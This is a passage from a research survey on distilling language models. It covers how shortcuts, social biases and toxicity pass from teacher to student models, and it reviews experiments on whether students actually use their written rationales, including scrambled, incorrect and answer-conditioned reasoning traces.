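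Limited capacity cannot explain this failure. The same small networks recognised about 90% of the birds when the training images had no digits, and SubDistill nearly doubled the smaller ResNet18's accuracy when all the training images had them. These students were large enough to learn the right features but learned easier ones instead. Capacity may still matter in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the smallest students had only two layers.

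The experiment does not measure inheritance, since it has no matched student trained on labels alone. It also used a planted cue that perfectly predicted the label, and the researchers tuned every method on validation images with random digits, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have. For text distillation, the result suggests that a teacher's correct answers will not stop a student from relying on a cue that always agrees with them. A rationale that describes the bird could help, as human rationales reduced reliance on planted cues in Ludan and colleagues' experiments. A developer who can see only a teacher's text cannot use SubDistill, because it requires the teacher's internal activations.

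### Bias in teacher-written text

Studies of text distillation have measured social biases more often than NLI heuristics. A social bias is not always a shortcut in the sense used here, because it may not help predict the right answer in the training data. But these studies show whether a student becomes more like the teacher whose text it is trained on.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, the teacher and student were usually the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The teacher wrote short biographies of people in six professions, and the researchers replaced 5% to 50% of a set of 3,600 real biographies with them. Some prompts named only a gender and a profession. Others described a man and a woman in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". For comparison, a matched student trained only on real biographies.

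Adding generated text made the student better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. The student also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men. A shortage of women in the generated text does not explain these differences, because Llama wrote more about women than men in five of the six professions when the prompt left gender open.

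After several rounds of generation and training, the salary gap had widened and the student had become less accurate for both men and women.

Results differed among the other models. Four Qwen3 models widened the salary gap in men's favour, as Llama had. After training on its own biographies, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and a distilled DeepSeek model also shifted toward women. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training to be fair made it overcorrect. To reduce bias, they tried putting a warning about possible bias before each generated text, hiding words that reveal gender or culture, and adding a loss that pulls generated and real text closer together. Each method helped in some settings but not in all.

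#### Students less biased than their teachers

Training a model on its own text cannot show whether bias passes between different models. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) trained students on answers from a different model as well as on the students' own answers. The 52,000 prompts were general instructions, not chosen to bring out bias. The researchers call any resulting change in the student passive inheritance, whether or not the student becomes more like its teacher.

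The table gives bias scores from BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A score of zero means no measured bias.

| Model | Age | Gender | Race | Religion | Disability | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, the teacher | 24.9 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| LLaMa2-7B before training | 20.3 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| LLaMa2-7B trained on Mixtral's text | 21.4 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
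| LLaMa2-7B trained on its own text | 18.7 | 8.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

After training on Mixtral's text, LLaMa2-7B had lower bias scores for gender, religion and disability than both Mixtral and the original LLaMa2-7B. Mixtral had scored higher than the original LLaMa2-7B in every category, so a student that copied its teacher should have become more biased in all of them.

The student in the last row is a good matched student because it had the same prompts and training but none of Mixtral's text. Measured against it, inheritance was −4.6 points for gender and −3.6 for disability, but +2.7 for age. Nationality bias rose from 1.9 to 5.8 in the student trained on Mixtral's text, but most of that increase also occurred in the matched student, which reached 5.1. Some of these differences may be noise.

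A student can also end up more biased than its teacher. LLaMa2-13B's disability score rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after it trained on text from LLaMa2-7B, which scored 5.7.

Toxicity usually rose after students trained on model-generated text. Shimabucoro and colleagues gave each model prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies and measured how often it produced one. Mixtral's rate rose from 69.7% to 99.3% after training on text from LLaMa2-7B, whose own rate was 79.7%. Imitation cannot be the whole cause, since the student ended up well above its teacher. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that further training makes models forget their safety training. Mixtral's rate also rose when it trained on its own text, though only to 80.7%.

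Some traits did pass to the student. Training on another model's text made students agree with that model more often when judging which of two answers was better, by up to 13.2%. Developers can also choose which traits to pass on. When Shimabucoro and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and trained students on the least toxic one, toxicity fell by up to 40%. What a student learns about a trait therefore depends on how often the trait appears in the training text. The teacher's score on a separate test may not reflect that frequency. Frequency may not explain every case either, since some preferences seem to pass through unrelated text.

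#### Stereotypes in distilled reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by asking whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. Another language model judged the replies and found stereotyping in 10.5% of the distilled models' replies to ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for standard instruction-following models.

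Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. But they did not measure how often DeepSeek-R1 itself stereotypes, so we can't tell whether the students copied it. Training on written reasoning does not always have this effect. A separate group of models, fine-tuned on curated reasoning traces, had a stereotyping rate of 4.5%. But when the prompt tried to provoke bias without naming a target group, that group did worse than the standard models, at 6.9% compared with 1.8%.

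### Tracing sentences to the teacher

Even when a distilled student writes something its teacher might have written, the student may have been able to write it before distillation. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to check this for text distillation. They have the distilled student answer new questions, split its reasoning into sentences, and calculate how probable each sentence is under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. For a sentence of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they use the geometric mean, so that long sentences do not score lower merely for being long:

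$$P = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big)$$

They then sort the sentences into four types, using a threshold to decide which differences are large:

| Type | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Shared | All three models give the sentence a similar probability |
| Teacher | The teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does |
| Student | The original student gives it a much higher probability than the teacher does |
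| Boosted | Teacher and original student roughly agree, but the distilled student's probability differs, usually upward |

On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the student analyses the question and plans its answer. In two DeepSeek students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers, and boosted sentences were more common in incorrect ones. Distillation can evidently strengthen a student's existing faults as well as introduce new ones.

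Liu and colleagues' method could help locate a shortcut, though they did not look for any. Suppose a distilled student writes "all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, so it follows". If the teacher gives that sentence a probability of 0.7 and the original student gives it 0.2, it probably came from the teacher. If both give it 0.4 and the distilled student gives it 0.7, distillation strengthened a tendency the student already had. The test would show only where the wording came from, and the student might have chosen its answer in some other way. The test also requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

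Liu and colleagues also used the method to choose training data. When the teacher had given several responses to a question, they kept the one with the most teacher sentences. Average accuracy was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than with random selection. If the teacher relied on a shortcut that was new to the student, sentences stating the shortcut would also count as teacher sentences, so this rule would favour responses that contain them.

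## Students that answer without using their own reasoning

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a distilled student whose answer did not come from its reasoning. A test question described a fuchsia dog leash and asked whether the leash was turquoise. The student correctly wrote that the leash was fuchsia, then answered yes.

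If a student can ignore its own rationale, a bad rule in the teacher's rationales might never affect its answers. But the student still has to choose an answer somehow, and the question may contain a shortcut. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about why someone brought a swimsuit to a ski resort. A student could pick the right option, "To swim in a heated pool", by matching "swim" with "swimsuit".

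### How the training loss permits this

The answer term of the rationale-distillation loss, defined earlier, is small whenever the student gives the right answer *a* a high probability. The student can get there by reading the rationale *p*, or by learning a rule that uses only the question *q*, so that

$$\pi(a \mid q, p) \approx \pi(a \mid q)$$

Suppose a cue in the question lets the student give the right answer a probability of 0.90. The loss on the answer is then about 0.105. If the student also used the rationale and raised the probability to 0.99, this loss would fall to about 0.010. That reduction of 0.095 is tiny beside the combined loss on hundreds of rationale tokens, so training does little to make the student use the rationale when it answers.

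A student may even score higher by ignoring the rationale. It trains on the teacher's rationales but has to write its own at test time, and these may be worse. For example, it might answer correctly 70% of the time when it relies on its own rationales and 80% of the time when it relies on the question alone.

Dai and colleagues suspect that the shortcut can also distort the rationale. In their account, the student settles on a "preset answer" as soon as it has read the question, and this limits what it writes next. The rationale would then agree with the answer without having led to it, which makes this failure harder to detect than the one in the dog leash example.

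### Training the answer to follow the rationale

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to fix both the teacher's text and the student's use of it. They first read 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for the yes/no questions in StrategyQA. They judged that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer, and a student has little to gain from reading such rationales.

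Their own teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, saw the correct answer before writing, a practice with risks of its own. To make the teacher use that answer, they chose each token by contrastive decoding. For every candidate token *t*, they compared its probability given the correct answer *a*\* with its probability given a perturbed answer *a*′, which was either blank or wrong:

$$\text{score}(t) = \log P(t \mid q, a^*, p_{<t}) + \log \frac{P(t \mid q, a^*, p_{<t})}{P(t \mid q, a', p_{<t})}$$

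Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 with either the correct or the wrong answer, so its score is −0.92. Another token has a probability of 0.3 with the correct answer and 0.1 with the wrong one, so its score is −0.11. The teacher generates the second token because its score is higher.

When asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, a teacher using ordinary decoding gave the rationale that the back is not a fruit. With decoding that contrasts the correct answer with the wrong one, it gave the rationale that the body needs the spine for support. In a human evaluation of StrategyQA rationales, contrastive decoding raised the share that supported the answer from 48% to 63% and the share that added new information from 65% to 82%.

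This method could also add artifacts. It gives high scores to tokens that are much more likely with one answer than with another, and the same property makes a word give away the answer. Wang and colleagues did not check whether their rationales contained more stock phrases tied to particular answers.

For the student, they added counterfactual training. The teacher writes a second rationale, *p*′, that argues for a wrong answer *a*′. The student receives the question and this rationale, and trains to give the wrong answer:

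$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_k \log \pi(a'_k \mid q, p', a'_{<k})$$

The loss covers only the answer tokens, so the student does not learn to write bad rationales. But it now sees the same question with two different answers, and only the rationale shows which one to give.

A keyword marks each example as factual or counterfactual, and for yes/no questions the wrong answer is always the opposite of the right one. A student could exploit this loophole by working out its usual answer from the question and reversing it whenever the counterfactual keyword appears. This would not work on multiple-choice questions, where the wrong answer is a random pick from several.

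Wang and colleagues measured reliance on the rationale in two ways. The first, a simplified version of leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), was how much more often the simulator predicted the student's answer when it saw the rationale as well as the question. This version doesn't adjust for leaked answers, so a student that picked its answer first and then wrote a matching rationale would also score well.

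In a second, more direct test, they randomly replaced half the tokens in the student's rationale, fed the result back to the student, and measured the drop in accuracy. A student trained on human rationales lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so it was barely using what it had written. Students trained on contrastive rationales lost more, and counterfactual training increased the drop further. These students' answers did depend on the rationale, though they may have been copying its conclusion rather than following its steps.

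The more faithful students were about as accurate as the others on new questions from the same datasets. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a greater ability to answer from the question alone.

### Separating the rationale from the answer

Dai and colleagues tested whether distilled reasoning carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They trained LLaMA2-7B on rationales that ChatGPT wrote for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks. For out-of-distribution tests, they used 61 other BIG-Bench tasks (BB-sub), the exam questions in AGIEval, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

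Their method, CasCoD, splits training into two steps. In the first, the student learns to write the rationale from the question. In the second, it receives the question and the teacher's rationale and learns to give the answer. A weight α, set to 0.3 in the main version, balances the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\sum_t \log \pi(p_t \mid q, p_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\sum_k \log \pi(a_k \mid q, p, a_{<k})$$

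The table shows accuracy in their experiments and in later ones by Xie and colleagues, which used the same student and tests. The out-of-distribution figures are averages over the four tests. "Separate tasks" is Hsieh and colleagues' method, and CoPeD, described below, is Xie and colleagues'.

| Training | In distribution, Dai and colleagues | Out of distribution, Dai and colleagues | In distribution, Xie and colleagues | Out of distribution, Xie and colleagues |
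|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 51.5 | 47.4 | – | – |
| Rationale, then answer | 54.2 | 38.8 | 58.5 | 40.7 |
| Separate tasks | 42.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| SCOTT | 42.4 | 27.9 | 43.1 | 28.7 |
| CasCoD | 59.4 | 47.2 | 60.2 | 47.3 |
| CoPeD | – | – | 69.8 | 48.7 |

Standard rationale distillation scored 2.7 points higher than label-only training on familiar tasks but 8.6 points lower on unfamiliar ones. CasCoD removed that deficit but did no better than label-only training on the unfamiliar tasks. SCOTT's low scores may understate how well it works. Its contrastive decoding needs the teacher's token probabilities, which were unavailable because ChatGPT was a black-box model, so these runs probably tested only the counterfactual half of the method.

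It is unclear why CasCoD succeeds. Dai and colleagues argue that removing the answer from the first step stops the question-to-answer shortcut from interfering with the rationale. But in standard distillation the answer comes after the rationale, so the student already predicts the rationale's tokens without seeing the answer. The two terms above are the same as in the standard loss apart from their weights, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. The other difference they mention is that a CasCoD student does not have to learn to write the linking phrase "Therefore, the answer is".

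The weights do not seem to explain the result either, since CasCoD beat standard distillation on out-of-distribution tasks at every weight tested. Perhaps supplying the linking phrase helps the student reach a usable answer on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody tested that. Dai and colleagues also tried computing both terms in a single pass, which did worse on every dataset. This is puzzling because the same weights should produce almost the same training signal.

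Nor is there much evidence that CasCoD made students rely more on their rationales. With ChatGPT and GPT-4 as simulators, the version of LAS that Wang and colleagues used rose only from 35.3 to 36.2. (For separate tasks it was 3.3, as one would expect when the student answers without writing a rationale.)

Dai and colleagues also looked for preset answers by making each student answer immediately, then comparing this answer with the one it gave after writing a rationale. The table shows the students' accuracy on two of the tests when they answered after writing a rationale.

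| Test and training | Immediate answer right | Immediate answer wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB-sub, standard | 47.5 | 20.3 | 27.2 |
| BB-sub, CasCoD | 57.4 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| AGIEval, standard | 30.6 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| AGIEval, CasCoD | 36.7 | 22.1 | 14.6 |

They read the higher figures for CasCoD as a sign that it suppresses wrong preset answers and reinforces right ones. But both figures would also rise if the student simply became more accurate. The difference between them better shows how closely the final answer tracks the immediate one. CasCoD widened that difference here, and by 11 and 14 points on the two ARC tests. Some of the difference arises because easy questions are easy with or without a rationale. Still, the test provides no evidence that CasCoD weakened the link between the question and the answer.

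### Learning to repair a bad rationale

CoPeD, the method of Xie and colleagues, adds practice at correcting mistakes. The teacher supplies a correct and an erroneous rationale for each question, and the student trains on two tasks:

1. Given the question, it writes the correct rationale, then the words "the rationale is right", then the answer.
2. Given the question, the erroneous rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", it writes the correct rationale.

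Xie and colleagues classify a rationale as correct if its final answer is right, which is the usual correctness filter. Because they know that this lets some bad reasoning through, they also give each example a weight. If its average losses on the rationale and the answer are *L*ₚ and *L*ₐ, its weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{L_p + L_a + |L_p - L_a|}{\tau}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2\max(L_p, L_a)}{\tau}\right)$$

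They wrote the first form, intending the sum to measure how reliable an example is and the absolute difference to measure how well its rationale fits its answer. But it simplifies to the second form, which depends only on the larger loss. With τ at 5, as in their main experiments, an example whose larger loss is 0.5 gets 1.8 times the weight of one whose larger loss is 2.0.

Text with low loss is easy for the student to predict, but it may be poorly reasoned. For example, if a teacher always justifies "entailment" by writing that all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, the student will soon predict both that explanation and the label with low loss. CoPeD would then give those examples more weight.

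With LLaMA2-7B as the student, CoPeD scored 9.6 points higher than CasCoD in distribution and 1.3 points higher out of distribution. The repair task without the weights scored 49.1% out of distribution, slightly better than full CoPeD. With Mistral-7B as the student, CoPeD again scored higher in distribution (75.2% vs. 70.5%), but CasCoD scored higher out of distribution (59.4% vs. 57.7%).

To measure reliance on the rationale, Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether the student's answer could be derived from its rationale. On the familiar tasks, yes verdicts averaged 74.2% for standard distillation, 77.4% for CasCoD and 81.2% for CoPeD, so mismatches like the one with the dog leash became less common. But, like the simulator score, this measure cannot show whether the student based its answer on the rationale or wrote the rationale to fit an answer it already had.

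CoPeD's training does not rule out preset answers. Its first task still pairs each question with only one answer, so a rule that maps questions directly to answers fits it as well as before, and its second task does not require an answer. Of the three methods, only SCOTT directly penalises such a rule, through its counterfactual examples.

Xie and colleagues also found that the students had barely learned to tell when their own rationales were wrong and needed repair. When the researchers had them revise only the rationales that had led to wrong answers, 15% to 30% of those answers became right, but a random guess on a four-option question would be right 25% of the time.

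### Moving, scrambling and trimming the rationale

Training on rationales helps students, which is odd if they often ignore their rationales. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) broke rationales down to find the useful part. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales, and the students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The table gives the students' average accuracy on three multiple-choice datasets.

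| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then the same tokens scrambled | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
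| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Rationales helped most when they came after the answer, where the student's own reasoning cannot affect its choice. Scrambling the rationale's tokens lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points in that position, but when the rationale came before the answer, scrambling reduced the score on QuaRel to 32.9%. QuaRel has two options per question, so this is worse than guessing and suggests that the students often failed to give a valid answer.

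To find the key tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues estimated how much each token in a rationale contributed to the answer of a GPT-2 student that wrote its rationale before its answer. They kept the top 15 from rationales that averaged 36 tokens. These tokens worked slightly better than the full text, even out of order. Words that people picked as important helped less, raising the QuaRel average to 73.4%. Words chosen only for their similarity to the answer, by a standard measure, did not help.

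The useful part seems to be a small set of words that connect the question with its answer. Training on them changes how the student handles the question. Wadhwa and colleagues examined GPT-2's layers on test questions that all three kinds of student had answered correctly. In 80% of cases, the student trained with the rationale after the answer gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The label-only student did not reach that level until layer 44.

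### Wrong steps with the right answer

Scrambling removes the order of the steps but keeps their vocabulary. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) does roughly the reverse, keeping the form of the reasoning but making its content wrong. It uses questions that a program can break into two steps, classifying the question and then finding the relevant fact in the text. A correct trace contains the right category and fact, while an incorrect trace has the same layout but contains a wrong category and a wrong fact. The correct answer comes after the trace in both cases.

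| Dataset and student | Label only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

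Training on correct traces gave better results in four of the seven comparisons, and training on incorrect traces did in the other three. One CoTemp question is where else a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University. The 1-billion-parameter Llama student trained on incorrect traces cited his time at a Royal Air Force college, which was in a different year, but then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia.

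The student in this experiment clearly answers without using its reasoning, but its training taught it to. Every trace pointed to the wrong fact, so the student could reduce its answer loss only by using the question and the text. This setup is almost the opposite of SCOTT's counterfactual training, in which the answer always follows the rationale. The experiment shows that students can learn to disregard reasoning that never supports the answer, but not that they disregard reasoning that usually supports it.

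Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the small students trained on incorrect traces were more likely to answer correctly when their own traces were correct. The χ² statistics were 0.34 and 2.93, below the 3.84 needed for significance, and the researchers conclude that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. If they were, a value as high as 2.93 would still arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak support for independence. The researchers ran the test only on students for which one would expect little connection.

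Some of the incorrect traces may also have been less wrong than intended. On CoTemp, the small Llama student trained on them still found the relevant fact 73.6% of the time by the researchers' measure, compared with 79.4% for the student trained on correct traces. On MARCO, the students trained on wrong facts found the right one more often than the others. Their score on this measure fell to zero only on bAbI, where the Llama student lost 8 points of accuracy.

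*Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes models trained from scratch to solve mazes, using the steps of a search algorithm as their reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues, summarising this companion study, report that accuracy held up when the researchers swapped these reasoning traces between mazes. *Position* (2025) concludes from this that the model may need a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the steps mean.

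### Wrong steps with the wrong answer

A correctness filter discards every rationale with a wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) trained students only on such rationales. Gemma-2-27B attempted each problem up to 64 times, and the researchers sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. The table gives the best test accuracy that each student reached during training.

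| Test and student | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 38 | 21 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, model-written solutions with wrong answers worked as well for training as those with right answers, and much better than correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues think model-written text is easier to learn because it is closer to what the student would write. In support of this, a 9-billion-parameter student's score on MATH rose from 30% to 37% when Gemma paraphrased the human solutions used for training.

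A solution can also reach a wrong answer through mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one, Gemma double-counted the ways of choosing four courses but still got the correct total of 9. The samples are small, but they suggest that filtering for correct answers can let through a good deal of bad reasoning.

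They then asked Gemma for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that had correct answers. As the flawed share rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the 2-billion-parameter student's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Before training, it had scored 12%. A student can evidently tolerate some bad reasoning, but the content of the text still affects it. Unlike in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment, the flawed solutions also had wrong final answers, so they gave the student nothing correct to learn from.

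Errors did more harm on Countdown, where the student must find a calculation that reaches a target number. Students trained on wrong-answer solutions were about half as accurate as those trained on right-answer ones. The question offers no easy cue to the answer, and a single wrong step makes the result wrong.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar dependence on steps in a task with no teacher model. A model had to apply a series of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a string of symbols. After training on three-step examples with the steps written out, it solved 79.3% of nine-step problems. Without written steps, it solved 5.1%. Leaving the current string and the remaining operations out of the written steps lowered accuracy on seven-step problems from 85.4% to 67.6%. Each operation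 needs the result of the previous one, so the model cannot easily skip to the answer. Students can often guess the answers to CommonsenseQA questions, which may be why they can answer them without using their rationales.

### What could still pass to the student

Suppose a teacher repeatedly writes in its MNLI rationales that a hypothesis follows because all its words appear in the premise. A student that ignores its own rationales would not apply this rule just because it had written it in one. It might still learn the shortcut from the questions and labels, but that would not count as inheritance.

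Even if students don't absorb the argument in a rationale, as the scrambling results suggest, they could still learn shortcuts from its words. Scrambling changes the order of the words but keeps the vocabulary, length and word frequencies, which are the features that hypothesis-only classifiers exploit. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models gained as much from 15 disordered tokens as from a full rationale, so they were learning which words go with which questions and answers. They could learn to associate a give-away word with an answer in the same way. If GPT-4 explained its contradictions by mentioning swimming pools, a scrambled explanation would still link "swimming" to "contradiction".

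None of these ablations measured reliance on a known shortcut. They measured accuracy on ordinary test questions, where a shortcut that worked in training will often still work. A more informative experiment would use a teacher whose rationales state the overlap heuristic. One student would train on those rationales, another on scrambled copies, and a third on the labels alone. If the second student had a larger accuracy gap than the third between HANS examples where the heuristic works and those where it fails, the words in the rationales would be enough to pass on the shortcut, even out of order.

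Training students to follow their own rationales more closely could make them inherit more of the teacher's shortcuts. SCOTT's counterfactual training teaches a student to give the answer a rationale supports, even when that answer is wrong. This makes the student less likely to jump from the question straight to an answer, but if it has learned to write "all the words match, so it follows", it also becomes more likely to answer on that basis.

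## Reasoning written backward from a known answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the term rationalization for showing a teacher the answer to a problem it has failed to solve. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, attempt every training question, and kept the rationales that reached the right answer. The model then retried the questions it had failed, with the answer in the prompt. Before training on the new rationales, they deleted the answer from the prompt, so that the model appeared to have reasoned without it. They then retrained the original model on both sets of rationales and repeated the process.

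Rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It also increased the share of CommonsenseQA questions used in training from about 70% to 87%, so the gain on that dataset may have come from the extra questions.

Deleting the answer means that the student learns to produce, from the question alone, text that the teacher wrote with access to the answer.

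### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues measured how much this mismatch harms training. They had Qwen3-8B write rationales for mathematics problems under two prompts. The blind prompt contained only the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only rationales with correct final answers to the 935 problems that the model solved under both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind rationales and another on the answer-conditioned ones, with identical settings.

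| Test | Blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, second-hardest level | 95.6 | 74.2 | 21.4 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (competition problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on the blind rationales left its score about the same and training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered it. AIME has only 60 problems over the two years, but the penalty was 26.7 to 28.3 points in all three training runs.

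The answer-conditioned rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test whether the shorter length caused the damage, Lee and colleagues cut each blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and kept the correct answer at the end. A student trained on the shortened rationales scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause.

The damaged student gave no answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. On problems that both students answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Its solutions were about 29% longer than the blind student's, although it had trained on shorter rationales.

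### The answer-first rate

Reasoning that starts from a known answer tends to mention the answer early. Lee and colleagues measure this with the answer-first rate (AFR), the share of rationales that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. If pos(*p*) is the relative position of the first mention in rationale *p*, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, then for a set of rationales *C*

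$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{pos}(p) < 0.2\big]$$

The rate was 26.6% for the blind rationales and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The difference also appeared in the students' own solutions to MATH-500 problems, where the prompt contained no answer. The blind student stated its final answer early in 36.5% of its solutions, close to the untrained model's 38.7%, while the answer-conditioned student did so in 48.7%. On the 387 problems that all three models solved, the two students differed by 9.4 points. Part of that gap comes from length, because the first fifth of a longer solution contains more text. When "early" means within a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

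The student trained on answer-conditioned rationales gave its answer early in 74% of its 62 wrong solutions, compared with 45% of its correct ones. One would expect this if the model guessed an answer first and then generated reasoning to support it.

To find out which rationales harmed student performance, Lee and colleagues split the 935 problems by whether the answer-conditioned rationale stated the answer early. For each group, they trained one student on the answer-conditioned rationales and another on the blind rationales for the same problems. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in one training run.

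| Problems | Blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early (438) | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| Answer stated later or never (497) | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The penalty was 21.2 points larger in the first group, and 16.9 points larger on average over three runs. Dropping the answer-first rationales would therefore remove much, but not all, of the harm.

Stating the answer early is not harmful in itself. The answer also appeared early in 48.9% of the blind rationales for the first group, and the student trained on them scored 94.0%. Presumably a model working blind states the answer early when it has already worked it out, whereas a model that was shown the answer can state it without any supporting reasoning.

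Lee and colleagues also edited each rationale in the first group to remove the line that first stated the answer, which was typically 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited rationales scored 88.8%, compared with 64.2% with the unedited ones, which recovers 83% of the loss. Because removing that line repaired most of the damage, the rest of the reasoning cannot have been as bad. This complicates the idea that these rationales argue backward throughout.

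### Seeing the answer and having to reach it

The harmful prompt contained both the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that would reach it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
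| Neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm came from the instruction. The last two penalties may be slightly too low because those students trained with a different memory-saving method. A blind student trained with that method scored 96.2% in one run. Against that baseline, the penalties would be 2.5 and 1.9 points.

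In a typical STaR-style dataset, only the problems that the teacher failed have answer-conditioned rationales. Lee and colleagues built such a dataset, in which 45.8% of the rationales were answer-conditioned. Qwen3-8B scored 4.0 points lower when trained on it than when trained on the blind rationales alone, even though the added rationales covered new problems.

How this fits with the gains in *STaR* probably depends on how much the student has left to learn. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.6% on MATH-500 before further training, 82.4% after training on answer-conditioned rationales, and 89.7% after training on blind ones. Answer-conditioned rationales look useful compared with no further training. Their disadvantage appears only in a comparison with blind rationales for the same problems, which Zelikman and colleagues did not make.

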